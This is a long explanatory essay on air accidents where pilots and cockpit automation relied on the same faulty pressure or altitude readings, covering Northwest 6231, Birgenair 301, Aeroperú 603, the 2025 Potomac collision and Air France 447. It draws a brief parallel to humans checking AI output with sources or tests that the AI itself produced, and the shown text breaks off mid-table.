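# When pilots and cockpit automation share the same faulty data, and what this means for human checks on AI

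## How pilots and flight computers check each other, and what makes a check independent

On an airliner, two pilots and a set of flight computers share the work of flying and check each other for mistakes. The pilots watch the autopilot and take over when it goes wrong. The computers sound a warning when the pilots fly too slowly, too fast or too close to the ground. But both rely on the same few sensors for most of their information about the aircraft's motion, and in cloud or at night the pilots may have little other information. When a sensor gives a false reading, the computers can act on it while the pilots see the same reading and notice nothing wrong.

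Accidents of this kind have occurred since 1974. The same problem has recently arisen in artificial intelligence, because people often review an AI system's answers or code using sources the system selected and test results it produced. Aviation's instruments and terms come first because aviation has the longer record, with detailed investigations and design rules that address the problem directly.

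### The instruments

*Flight Instruments*, a chapter of a pilots' handbook from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains how aircraft instruments use air pressure to measure both airspeed and altitude. A pitot probe, or pitot tube, takes in total pressure through an opening at the front. Total pressure is the pressure of still air, called static pressure, plus the extra pressure from the aircraft's motion. A static port, a small hole in the side of the aircraft, takes in static pressure alone. The airspeed indicator uses the difference between total and static pressure to show speed. The altimeter and the vertical speed indicator use only static pressure, which falls as the aircraft climbs.

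A completely blocked pitot tube traps the pressure it held when it closed. As the aircraft climbs, static pressure drops, the difference between it and the trapped pressure grows, and the indicated airspeed rises even though the aircraft is flying no faster. A blocked static port freezes the altimeter reading and also makes the indicated airspeed wrong.

Other sensors work on different principles. An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on the outside of the aircraft that lines up with the airflow. It measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Above a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A radio altimeter measures height by timing a radio echo from the ground directly below, and is useful only when the aircraft is low. An inertial unit uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out pitch, bank and ground speed, and has no opening to the air that could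 clog.

How these sensors reach the pilots varies by aircraft type. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, describes the Airbus A330's systems at length in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on the loss of Air France 447 after ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes. The A330 has three pitot probes and six static pressure sensors, which feed three units. Each unit combines an inertial unit with an air data computer, which turns the pressures into airspeed, altitude and related values. One set of probes serves the captain's side, another serves the first officer's, and the third is on standby. Each pilot has a primary display that shows attitude, speed, altitude and vertical speed. A separate standby instrument takes its pressure directly from the standby probes, bypassing the third air data computer. A fault in that computer therefore doesn't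 affect the standby instrument, but ice in the standby pitot probe corrupts the airspeed readings from both.

Two guidance computers run the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director. The flight director is a pair of bars on the primary display that show the pilot which way to pitch and bank. In one of the A330's display modes, the bars represent the autopilot's own orders. If they are centred while the autopilot is flying, the pilot can tell that the autopilot is following its calculation, but not whether that calculation started from a correct airspeed.

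Once the A330's automatic stall protection has dropped out, the stall warning sounds when the highest valid angle of attack passes a threshold. The pilots do not see the angle itself. The threshold varies with Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), which comes from the pressure probes, so even this warning depends partly on the airspeed system. The computed airspeed also goes to the flight controls, the engine controls, the slats and flaps, the transponder that reports to air traffic control, and the ground proximity warning, which alerts the crew when the aircraft is dangerously close to terrain.

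### How pilots and computers compare readings

Pilots compare displays across the cockpit. The captain's and first officer's airspeeds normally come from different probes, so a difference between them is evidence that at least one is false. *Degraded Flight Instrument Display*, a guidance document for flight crews, lists such a difference as a sign of a malfunction, along with a stall warning on only one side and an overspeed warning that does not fit the aircraft's attitude and power. Emergency checklists typically begin by having the pilots check the standby instrument for a third reading, and they accept the value that two of the three instruments agree on.

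The magazine Flight Safety Australia, describing a course on flight in icing, says it is straightforward to eliminate the bad reading when an aircraft has two pitot-static systems, assuming only one is unreliable. The course also offers a method that needs no second probe. A pilot who knows the pitch attitude and power setting knows roughly what speed and climb to expect, and an indication far from that is suspect.

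Flight computers compare sensors by voting, a rule for picking one value from several. The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers drop it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and revert to a control mode with fewer protections. The guidance computers make their own comparison, and they need at least two valid air data sources and two valid inertial sources to keep the flight director working.

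Taking the middle of three readings protects well against one bad sensor, however wrong its reading. It fails when two sensors make the same error. Suppose the true airspeed is 270 knots and two iced probes both give 180. The middle value is 180, so the computers reject the third probe's correct reading.

The A330 also compares the voted airspeed with its recent values. If the voted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers revert to the reduced mode, whether or not the probes agree. This check could catch three probes icing over together if they ice over quickly, but it would miss a slow drift.

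### What independence requires

All of these are cross-checks, which compare two indications, or a person's judgment with a machine's, to reveal errors in either. A cross-check is useful only if it is also an independent check, meaning that it is no more likely to fail when the thing it checks has failed. A check can lose its independence through a shared input, which is a reading, signal or document that both the checker and the checked rely on, or through a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several nominally separate sources fail together. The usual remedy is a dissimilar reference, a source for the same quantity that works on a different physical principle or from different data. Pitch and power are a dissimilar reference for airspeed, whereas a second pitot probe works on the same principle as the first.

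Regulators have also struggled to define independence. The FAA's 1988 guidance on aircraft systems listed, among its principles of safe design, isolation of components "so that the failure of one does not cause the failure of another", which it said "is also termed independence". Taken alone, that is a weak requirement. Two probes that ice over in the same cloud meet it because neither blockage causes the other, yet both read low at the same time.

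The replacement circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), closes the gap by defining several failures together as one "single failure" unless the manufacturer can demonstrate that they are independent. It gives failures from a common cause as an example, so three iced probes count as one failure. This matters because the rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, and because manufacturers calculate the probability of combined failures by multiplying the individual probabilities. In one of the circular's examples, a hidden fault is present one time in 1,000 and a second failure occurs once in a million flight hours. Together they give one catastrophe in a billion hours, which regulators accept as extremely improbable, but the calculation is valid only if no single event can cause both faults.

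The FAA warns in the same document that assumed independence may not exist in practice, and it sets out three ways to check. Engineers examine equipment that sits close together in the aircraft, consider outside events such as fire, lightning and bird strikes, and look for errors in specification, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several units alike.

### Three ways of losing the check

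The simplest way for a check to lose its independence is for one sensor to feed both the pilot and the automation. If the autopilot and the captain's display both take airspeed from the left-hand probe, a false reading can make it look to the captain as though the autopilot is holding the right speed. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a single angle-of-attack sensor similarly drove an automatic control function. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Instrument systems* (2024), requires a means of connecting the first pilot's instruments to systems independent of those at the other crew stations. It also requires that one display of attitude, direction, airspeed and altitude remain available after any single failure. But one correct display among three helps the crew only if they can tell which one it is.

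Separate sensors can also fail from one cause. Where an aircraft must have duplicate airspeed indicators, the Code of Federal Regulations requires their pitot tubes to be far enough apart that a collision with one bird cannot damage both. Distance does not protect against ice, for which the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required a heated tube or an equivalent. But the BEA explains that ice crystals at high altitude can enter a probe faster than the heating element and drain holes can clear them. The crystals build up inside the tube, with no ice visible outside, and the measured total pressure falls towards static pressure. The blockage usually lasts a minute or two. Probes of the same design in the same cloud reach the limit of their heating and drainage together, however far apart they are on the fuselage.

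A check can also lose its independence less obviously, when several displays derive from one value. The BEA gives figures for an A330-200 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, flying into a 30-knot headwind, when an iced probe reduces the computed Mach number to 0.3. Indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97. Displayed altitude falls to about 34,700 feet, because the computer corrects static pressure by an amount that depends on Mach number. The outside temperature appears to rise from −54 °C to −31 °C, and the computed true airspeed drops from 461 knots to 182. A pilot who compares these numbers will find them consistent, but their consistency is no evidence that they are correct, because they all depend on the same faulty pressure measurement.

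The wind reading in the same example, by contrast, is obviously wrong. The inertial unit calculates wind by subtracting true airspeed from ground speed. The ground speed, about 431 knots, is still right, but the airspeed is false, so a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind. A derived value can expose an error when the computer combines a false input with a true one. This is a reason to check the less prominent parts of a display, though a busy crew may not do so.

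### Telling a lost check from a careless one

A shared false reading is a different problem from inattention. People who monitor reliable automation look at it less often, and they may accept its output over their own better evidence. In an accident record, these lapses can look much like a shared false reading, because in both cases the aircraft went wrong and the crew did not step in. The test is whether a fully attentive person with the crew's training could have seen the error from what the cockpit displayed. If so, the remedy is to improve attention, workload, training or alerts. If not, urging pilots to be more vigilant won't help, because closer attention to a false reading would not show them that it is false.

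The test does not always give a clear answer, as the wind reading shows. That clue would in principle have been visible, but only for perhaps a minute and amid alarms. Hindsight makes such clues seem more obvious than they were. It is fairer to ask what share of competent crews would have caught the error in the time they had than to ask for a yes or no.

Certification practice makes that share hard to see. Where a safety analysis relies on the crew to act, the FAA expects the manufacturer to verify that the system provides the indication the crew needs, that they will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable chance of responding in time. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the crew's action as taken. This is sensible when a pump fails and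 its warning light works, but much less reliable when the fault is in the readings pilots would use to recognise a problem.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation fails because of its own faults on 1 flight in 10,000 and because of bad inputs on another 1 in 10,000. Pilots catch 90% of the errors that come from the automation's own faults, because their instruments are correct and the errors stand out. They catch only 10% of the errors that come from bad inputs, because their instruments are wrong in the same way.

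| Cause of error (invented figures) | Errors per 100,000 flights | Share that pilots catch | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation's own fault | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Bad input | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 50% | 10 |

An analyst might measure the 90% in a simulator by injecting autopilot faults while the instruments stay correct. If the analyst then applies it to all 20 errors, they will predict 2 missed errors, when the true number is 10. In general, with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂, the number missed in *N* flights is *N*[*p*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *c*₂)], and the analyst has used *c*₁ for both catch rates.

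The formula also shows which improvements help most. Training that raised the first catch rate from 90% to 99% would cut missed automation faults tenfold but lower the total only from 10 to 9.1, and even a perfect rate would leave 9. A dissimilar reference that raised the second catch rate from 10% to just 50% would lower the total to 6. These results depend on how common bad inputs are. If they arose on only 1 flight in a million, the analyst would predict 1.01 missed errors against a true 1.09, so the shortcut would cause little error.

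The pilots' skill and alertness stay the same throughout this example, but the pilots are a good check on one cause of error and a poor check on another. It therefore makes little sense to call a person an independent check without naming the error.

That leaves three questions to ask about each case. The first is whether the error was visible in anything the cockpit displayed, including readings that nobody had reason to consult. The answer may be a matter of degree. The second is whether there was a source with a different cause of failure. For a pilot, this might be pitch and power, a radio altimeter or the view from the window. For someone reviewing an AI system's answer, it might be a document that the system did not fetch. The third is whether anyone used that source and, if not, why not. A crew may not know that it exists, may not have time to reach it, or may see it but disbelieve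 it because two false readings agree with each other and contradict it.

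## Blocked pressure probes: Northwest 6231, Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603

Once ice or mud has sealed a pitot probe, the airspeed reading changes only with static pressure, which falls as altitude increases. The indicated airspeed therefore rises as the aircraft climbs and falls as it descends, regardless of its actual speed.

The conversion from pressure to speed is

*V* = 661.5 × √(5[(Δ*p*/1,013 + 1)^(2/7) − 1])

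where *V* is the indicated airspeed in knots, Δ*p* is total minus static pressure in hectopascals (hPa), 1,013 hPa is standard pressure at sea level, and 661.5 knots is the speed of sound there. Suppose mud seals the probe of a parked aircraft at sea level and traps air at 1,013 hPa. In a standard atmosphere, the indicator then gives these readings as the aircraft climbs:

| Altitude (feet) | Static pressure (hPa) | Trapped minus static (hPa) | Indicated airspeed (knots) |
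|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,013 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 995 | 18 | 105 |
| 2,000 | 942 | 71 | 207 |
| 5,000 | 843 | 170 | 315 |
| 10,000 | 697 | 316 | 420 |

The calculation doesn't use the aircraft's true speed, so at 5,000 feet the indicator shows 315 knots whether the aircraft is flying at 250 knots or is about to stall.

The usual response to a high airspeed reading makes this error worse. The pilot raises the nose to slow down. The aircraft then climbs faster, static pressure falls faster, and the indicated speed rises faster while the real speed drops. An autopilot using the same reading also raises the nose.

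A partly blocked probe can cause the opposite error. If ice closes the inlet but leaves the drain hole open, the trapped air escapes and the reading falls towards zero, as it did on Air France 447.

### Northwest 6231: three probes, one false speed

On 1 December 1974, a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 took off from New York for Buffalo with only its three crew members aboard and crashed 12 minutes later. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) describes separate pitot probes for the captain's airspeed indicator, the first officer's indicator and the flight data recorder, and calls the three systems completely independent. But all three probes needed heat to stay clear of ice, and the crew had left the heaters off.

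The NTSB could not determine why the probe heat was off. On the voice recording, the second officer skips an item on the pre-takeoff checklist, and the first officer, who had 46 hours as a 727 copilot, answers two items at once. Five clicks follow. The NTSB thought the first officer might have reversed the switches, turning the engine anti-ice on and the probe heat off.

Ice sealed the probes at about 16,000 feet. Investigators could reproduce the recorded speeds above that height only by assuming that total pressure stayed at its value for 15,675 feet and 302 knots. With that pressure trapped, the formula above gives about 430 knots at 24,800 feet, where the recorder showed 420. The real speed had been falling for two minutes. Boeing calculated that it was 165 knots when the recorder showed 412.

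The crew noticed that the climb was odd. The first officer remarked that they were doing 340 knots while climbing at 5,000 feet a minute, and the second officer put it down to the aircraft being light. When an overspeed horn sounded at 23,000 feet, the captain told the first officer to pull back and let the aircraft climb. Then a second horn sounded, using pressure from the recorder's own probe. The two airspeed indicators agreed with each other, as did the two horns, but ice had corrupted the pressure supplied to all four. The NTSB concluded that the agreement between the two indicators must have strongly influenced the pilots.

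The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started less than ten seconds after the overspeed warning began. On the 727 it works from angle of attack and has no connection to the airspeed system, so the crew had a working independent check. But the first officer took the vibration for Mach buffet, the shaking that shock waves cause when an aircraft flies too fast for its altitude. This was a natural mistake at an indicated 412 knots. The captain ordered him to pull up, and the aircraft stalled seconds later.

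The NTSB held that the crew should have recognized the airspeed error, and that the attitude indicators gave them enough information to do so. The nose was nearly 30° above the horizon, about 25° higher than in a normal climb, and at that attitude not even an extreme updraft could have kept the speed rising. Stall buffet also feels substantially different from Mach buffet.

The NTSB also reviewed other incidents of possible pressure-probe icing, which largely support its view. In every case the crew went back to flying by attitude, and none ended in catastrophe. Yet many of those pilots also failed to work out why the indicated speed was rising and blamed unusual weather, even though some understood how the system measured airspeed. They stayed safe because they could hold a normal pitch attitude without knowing what was wrong with the instrument.

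### Birgenair 301: one bad speed among five

Both pilots on the Northwest flight saw the same false airspeed, but on Birgenair 301 only the captain did. The Boeing 757 left Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic for Frankfurt on the night of 6 February 1996 and crashed into the sea within five minutes of take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. The *Final Aviation Accident Report* by the Dominican accident investigation board (JIAA) concludes that the captain's pitot probe was blocked, probably by mud or debris from an insect. The aircraft had not flown for 20 days, and investigators believed that ground staff had left the probe covers off. Nobody recovered the probe, so the insect explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

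The recorded speeds closely match those expected from a probe sealed on the ground. The formula gives about 324 knots at 5,344 feet and 357 knots at 6,688 feet. The flight recorder, which took its airspeed from the captain's side, showed 327 and 352 knots.

During the take-off run the captain said his airspeed indicator was not working. He had plenty of runway left to stop, but he continued, with the first officer calling out the speeds. At about 500 feet he said the indicator had started working. At that height, a probe sealed at sea level produces a false reading of a little over 100 knots, which keeps rising as the aircraft climbs, as a pilot would expect after take-off. At 3,500 feet he asked for the centre autopilot, which took its airspeed from the same source as his own display.

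About 20 seconds later, alert messages appeared and the crew began to suspect that something was wrong. The JIAA counts five speed indications in the cockpit: the captain's, the first officer's, a standby instrument, and a ground speed on each pilot's screen. In the 45 seconds before the overspeed warning, the crew had this in front of them:

| Indication | Reading | Correct? | What the crew did with it |
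|---|---|---|---|
| Captain's airspeed | 327 knots, rising to 352 | No | The captain called it wrong |
| First officer's airspeed | 200 knots, falling | Yes | The first officer read it out and the captain called it wrong too |
| Standby airspeed | Not recorded | Apparently | Both pilots called it correct, then left it |
| Ground speed, both screens | About 212 knots, falling to 199 | Yes | Nobody mentioned it |
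| Pitch attitude | About 15° nose-up | Yes | Nobody mentioned it |

The usual rule of accepting the value on which two of three instruments agree would have shown that the captain's airspeed was wrong. Both pilots said that the "alternate" was correct, which investigators took to mean the standby indicator, but neither compared it aloud with the other two. Nobody turned the captain's instrument selector to its alternate source, which would have put the first officer's good airspeed on the captain's display. The JIAA adds that the autopilot could then have used it as well.

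The crew did not rely on the correct airspeed readings, partly because no alert identified the problem. The 757 had no caution for erroneous airspeed, and the messages the crew saw were about the rudder ratio and the Mach trim, two systems that depend on airspeed. The JIAA later asked for the flight manual to tell pilots that the two messages together might mean the airspeed indicators disagreed. Without that knowledge, the captain attributed the messages to the aircraft having stood too long on the ground. He mentioned the elevators as another possibility and said, "We don't believe them". The crew started checking circuit breakers.

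The false speed also had more support than the true one. At 6,688 feet the overspeed warning sounded, because the captain's air data computer generated it from his airspeed reading. The captain said it did not matter and had its circuit breaker pulled. The warning, the captain's display and the autopilot's behaviour all indicated that the aircraft was flying too fast, while only instrument readings with no alarm indicated otherwise. After the horn stopped, the first officer mentioned a speed of 350 knots, and shortly afterwards the crew reduced power, acting on a reading they had already rejected aloud.

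The autopilot was holding the nose high to reduce speed, although the aircraft was already too slow. The pitch reached 18° before the stick shaker started, 24 seconds after the overspeed warning. The autopilot disconnected soon after, when it reached the limit of its control authority. The relief captain twice said "ADI", the name of the attitude indicator, and investigators believed he was urging the others to lower the nose. The first officer said "nose down". The nose stayed up for almost another minute while the captain asked why they were not climbing. The aircraft hit the water less than 90 seconds after the stick shaker began.

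The JIAA gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to recognise the stick shaker as a stall warning and to carry out a recovery. The finding has firm support, because investigators flew a similar profile in a simulator and found that the aircraft could recover. The airline's manual also gave pitch and power settings for flight with unreliable airspeed, but nobody looked them up. Later simulator trials, however, showed that an overspeed warning together with a stick shaker confused many experienced pilots, so it is hard to blame the accident on one unusually weak crew. Three cockpit instruments plainly showed the error but gave no alarm. The crew had to trust them over a warning horn, with less than three minutes between the first alert and the crash, and after the captain had already explained the trouble away.

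### Aeroperú 603: an altitude returned by radio

Eight months later, the crew of another 757 had no reliable pressure instruments. Aeroperú 603 left Lima for Santiago shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996 with 70 people aboard. The aircraft had come in for repairs after a bird strike. Fear of Landing's *“It must be fictitious!” Aeroperu 603* recounts that a mechanic cleaning the fuselage put masking tape over the static ports to keep polish out, and the tape was left on. The journalist Ramon Lopez reported that searchers found three of the static ports covered when they began to recover the wreckage.

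Blocked static ports falsify altitude and vertical speed as well as airspeed, so they affect more readings than a blocked pitot probe does. If the ports on Aeroperú 603 had been perfectly sealed, the altimeters would have stayed at the height of the airfield. *The Aeroperu B757 Accident*, a page by the RVS research group in Bielefeld, Germany, reports that salvagers recovered them stuck at over 9,000 feet. Some air must therefore have escaped past the tape during the climb and not got back in fast enough during the descent.

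That error also made the indicated airspeed far too high near sea level. If the static lines hold the pressure for 9,700 feet while the pitot probes are at sea-level pressure, the difference is 308 hPa, and the airspeed formula gives about 415 knots for an aircraft standing still. Any actual airspeed raises the reading further. The crew could get an overspeed warning and a stall warning at the same time, although only the stall warning was genuine.

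The pilots realised almost at once that their instruments were behaving erratically. They declared an emergency and sensibly looked for a source outside the aircraft, asking the air traffic controller for their altitude. But ordinary air traffic radar does not measure height. The aircraft's transponder sends an altitude when the radar interrogates it, and the 757's transponder got that altitude from the same air data that drove the cockpit altimeter. When the controller read the altitude off the screen and the pilots compared it with their own, neither side realised that it was the same number.

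Such a comparison has no value as evidence about the altitude, because the two figures would agree whether the altimeter was right or thousands of feet wrong. But to the crew, the agreement must have seemed a strong confirmation, since it came from another person using another machine on the ground.

The controller could also give the pilots an approximate speed, which was an independent measurement because radar can calculate speed from changes in an aircraft's position. This speed disagreed with the cockpit readings. The altitude the controller gave them only repeated the aircraft's own false reading, but nothing indicated to the pilots which figure was independent, and they relied on the altitude. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin wrote a month after the crash that the decisive action was starting the descent on the basis of the false altitude report.

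The radio altimeter was still accurate because it doesn't need a static port, and so was the ground proximity warning, which relies on it. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official Peruvian investigation, states that the crew did not respond to correctly functioning stall and ground proximity warnings or use the radio altimeter. They were flying over the ocean in the dark, and since take-off they had heard many alarms, some true, some false, and several that contradicted each other. The ground warning would probably have seemed like another false alarm, because the pressure altimeter and the controller both gave their altitude as more than 9,000 feet.

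The crew could have used the radio altimeter to tell which alarms were true. On the 757, it shows a height only below 2,500 feet, and tape cannot affect it, so any reading meant the aircraft was not at 9,700 feet. Knowing those two facts was enough, even if the crew did not trust the exact number. They also had far more time than the Birgenair crew, since the left wingtip struck the water about 25 minutes after they declared the emergency. The aircraft rose briefly, rolled over and crashed, killing everyone aboard.

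The pilots lacked a clear idea of which readings came from the static ports. The controller had meanwhile arranged for a Boeing 707 to take off and guide them in. Flying alongside with its own static ports, it could have given them a true altitude, but it came too late. The NTSB afterwards recommended that static port covers carry conspicuous warning flags, as Lopez reported. That would prevent this kind of blockage, but it would not help a crew whose ports had failed for another reason.

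### The 2025 Washington collision: a smaller error in the same place

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet approaching Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The accident did not involve probes blocked by tape, mud or ice. The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River with a ceiling of 200 feet, and its radio altimeter read 278 feet at the collision.

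The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) attributes the collision mainly to factors such as the placement of the helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and an overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also lists as a cause the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how errors within tolerance could add up in their barometric altimeters, which use static pressure. As a result, the helicopter crew flew above the route's ceiling.

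The static ports were open, but the pressure at them differed from that of the surrounding atmosphere. Brotak (2026), in *Fatal Discrepancy*, describes NTSB tests on three other Black Hawks. With the engines off, their altimeters were off by 29 to 45 feet, which was acceptable. With the rotors turning, they read 80 to 100 feet too low, apparently because the downwash raised the pressure at the ports. External fuel tanks made the disturbance worse. In test flights over the river, according to FlightGlobal, the barometric altimeter read 80 to 130 feet below the radio altimeter. The Army's yearly inspection could not reveal this error because mechanics did it on the ground with the rotors stopped.

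The design of the helicopter's barometric altimeters makes it likely that they were wrong together. The left and right altimeters take static pressure from separate lines, but the NTSB describes both lines as opening at the same two probes, one on each side of the cockpit roof, so disturbed air at the probes affects both altimeters. In a presentation to its board meeting, the NTSB (2026) concluded that the crew probably saw an altitude 100 feet too low and believed they were within the limit. However, AccuWeather's *Black Hawk helicopter’s altimeter may have been off* reports that the pilot and the instructor read out two different altitudes shortly before the crash. The two altimeters may therefore have shared most of an error without showing the same altitude.

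The left and right altimeters had the same error, so comparing them with each other could not have exposed it, but comparing either with the radio altimeter could have. The two kinds of altimeter are side by side in the Black Hawk's cockpit, and they should nearly agree over the Potomac, which is at sea level. A gap of about 100 feet is large when the ceiling is 200 feet. The second radio altimeter display would have added no information, since it repeats the height measured by the first.

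The crew probably did not make that comparison. Brotak reports no indication that they referred to the radio altimeter. An Army witness told the NTSB's hearing that pilots tend to use it as their main reference, but the NTSB found that crews were trained to keep to route ceilings by the barometric altimeter. Pilots are also used to seeing the two differ, because over land the barometric altimeter shows height above sea level and the radio altimeter shows height above the ground. A pilot who noticed the gap would still have had to recognize that this time it meant an error, and work out which instrument was wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Army knew of Black Hawk altitude errors years before DCA crash* reports that engineers at the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had recommended printing the known error ranges in the pilots' manuals, but the Army did not do so.

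The error probably also reached systems outside the cockpit, much as it did on Aeroperú 603. The right-hand barometric altimeter supplies the helicopter's transponder with altitude in steps of 100 feet, so anyone checking the crew's altitude by radar would have relied on the same low reading. The jet's collision avoidance system also uses transponder replies to calculate relative altitude. This probably mattered little here, because the system does not issue instructions to climb or descend once a landing aircraft is below 900 feet.

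## Air France 447: iced probes, returning guidance bars and a disbelieved stall warning

The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected within about two seconds of the first false airspeed reading, whereas the one on Birgenair 301 had kept flying by a false airspeed until it reached the limit of its control authority. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, a pilot said aloud that they had lost the speeds. The Airbus A330 still stalled within about a minute and fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. The accident shows how a false reading can cause harm even after pilots have stopped believing it.

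### The first minute

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, among storm clouds near the equator. The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right seat was flying, while the one in the left seat, who had over five times as many hours on that type of aircraft, was monitoring. They had just slowed to about Mach 0.8.

The BEA reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders and the guidance computers' memories. The first officer's airspeed reading began to fall between 2 h 10 min 03.5 s and 05 s, and the captain's fell for less than a second at 04 s. The guidance computer running the autopilot rejected both sources. It needs two valid sources, so the autopilot disconnected at 05 s. When the third source's reading fell at 07 s, the automatic thrust disconnected and the flight director bars disappeared.

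The flight control computers had meanwhile switched to alternate law, the A330's reduced control mode. The automatic stall protection no longer worked, and the sidestick moved the roll controls directly. A gust rolled the aircraft 8° to the right. The flying pilot took over, made large sideways movements of the stick and pulled it back.

The pilot may have made that first pull to regain height that the aircraft had not lost. The displayed altitude fell along with the airspeed, as in the BEA's example of an iced probe. It dropped by about 330 feet on the right-hand display, and the pilot may also have seen a descent rate of about 600 feet a minute.

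That would explain a brief correction, but he continued to pull back. The pitch, normally about 2.5° in cruise, reached 11° in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The BEA could not establish why he kept pulling. It suggests that he may have been absorbed in controlling the roll or acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or that turbulence may have distorted his sense of the aircraft's movement.

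The monitoring pilot noticed the climb. "According to all three you're climbing," he said, apparently meaning the three altimeters, and he asked his colleague several times to descend. The altimeters were a good check because icing had shifted their readings by only a few hundred feet, much less than the aircraft had climbed. The flying pilot eased the nose down. The BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) records that the rate of climb fell to 700 feet a minute. But by then the aircraft was at about 37,500 feet, had lost a lot of speed and was still climbing.

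The monitoring pilot also switched the right-hand display to the third air data source, probably to give the flying pilot a valid speed. But the display's original source was about to recover, while the third was still giving a false speed, so the switch prolonged the error. The flying pilot's display showed a wrong airspeed for up to 61 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on the left-hand display.

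At 2 h 10 min 51 s the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot selected full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16° and began to fall.

### Guidance that came back

Once the autopilot and automatic thrust have disconnected, they stay off until a pilot presses a button. The flight director bars behave differently. Unless someone switches the flight director off, they return as soon as two air data sources and two inertial sources have been valid for about a second. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching it off. This crew did not, and the bars came and went:

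| Time after 2 h 10 min | Bars | Vertical target |
|---|---|---|
| Until 08 s | Shown | Hold cruise altitude |
| 08–17 s | Gone | |
| 17–21 s | Shown | Return to cruise altitude |
| 21–26 s | Gone | |
| 26–36 s | Shown | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 36–42 s | Gone | |
| 42–43 s | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 43–47 s | Gone | |
| 47–100 s | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

The left-hand speed was false until 36 s, and the third source stayed false for another half minute. Any two sources that agreed between 17 s and 36 s must therefore have included a false one. The computers test whether the speeds agree, and iced probes can give matching false speeds. The BEA found two earlier flights on which an autopilot was back in use while two airspeeds matched but were both wrong.

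By 47 s, the speeds from the captain's and first officer's probes were correct, but the guidance bars were still directing the pilot to continue a climb that his own inputs had started. The bars had come back in a mode that holds a rate of climb or descent. Its targets were close to the aircraft's actual rates of climb, so the mode had apparently adopted the current rate when it engaged. Accurate airspeed could not correct the guidance, because the error was in the target rate.

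Only a line of mode labels on the display showed the change, and neither pilot called it out. Near its ceiling and losing speed, an aircraft has to keep raising its nose to hold a climb. The BEA estimates that the bars could have led the flying pilot to a pitch of about 12.5°. His actual pitch stayed close to the bar and on average slightly above it, so he was probably trying to follow it. He may have thought it would still take him back to the cruising altitude. The disappearances may even have made the bars more believable, since a pilot could assume that the computer would show them only when they were valid.

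### Messages about everything except airspeed

The A330 has a central screen that lists failures and, in most cases, the actions to take. During the first minute it listed the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust and some flight protections. No message mentioned the airspeed, although the computers had rejected it and the monitor that triggered alternate law was designed to detect ice in several probes. The messages showed only the effects of the false speeds, so the crew had to work out the common cause themselves.

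One line in the list of messages gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no minimum. The BEA thinks this could make a crew believe that flying too fast was the main danger. The list also changed quickly as higher-priority messages replaced others, and the monitoring pilot read it out in fragments when he might have been watching the pitch.

The cause was easier to see on the ground. The aircraft had automatically sent maintenance messages to Air France. At 5 h 17, three hours after the crash, Air France staff were still trying to reach the crew by satellite telephone when an officer at the airline's maintenance centre said the problem seemed to be in the pitot probes.

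### A stall warning that needed airspeed

The A330's stall warning depends on the pitot probes in two ways, even though it works from angle of attack and so seems to offer an independent check on airspeed. Both dependencies affected this flight.

The first is the threshold, which varies with Mach number. At Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the angle that sets off the warning. The early pull triggered it at 10 s for 0.9 seconds and at 13 s for 0.4 seconds. It should have sounded for longer, but the BEA concludes that all three computed Mach numbers had probably fallen so low that the threshold jumped to about 10°, stopping the warning while the angle of attack was still too high for the aircraft's real speed. The crew therefore first heard the warning as two short bursts, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What is that?"

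The second is a cut-off at low speed. To prevent false warnings, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid if all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because a vane needs enough airflow to line up properly. But once the angle of attack had passed 40°, the air was probably meeting the pitot probes too obliquely for them to measure airspeed correctly, and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots during a real stall. The warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds when it stopped, just as the captain came back into the cockpit.

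The cut-off also reversed the feedback to the flying pilot. When he pushed the nose down, the measured speeds rose, the vane readings became valid and the warning started again, only to stop when he pulled up. The warning restarted ten times before the impact, and at least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. This pattern could have misled him, though nothing on the voice recording shows that it did.

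The cut-off probably did not decide the outcome. The BEA thought that by 2 h 12 min only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. But the cut-off did make it less likely that the captain would work out what was wrong, even late.

### What the pilots could still rely on

| Information | Condition after the autopilot disconnected |
|---|---|
| Airspeed | False for 29 seconds on the left, 54 on the standby instrument and up to 61 on the right; then correct on all three until deep in the stall |
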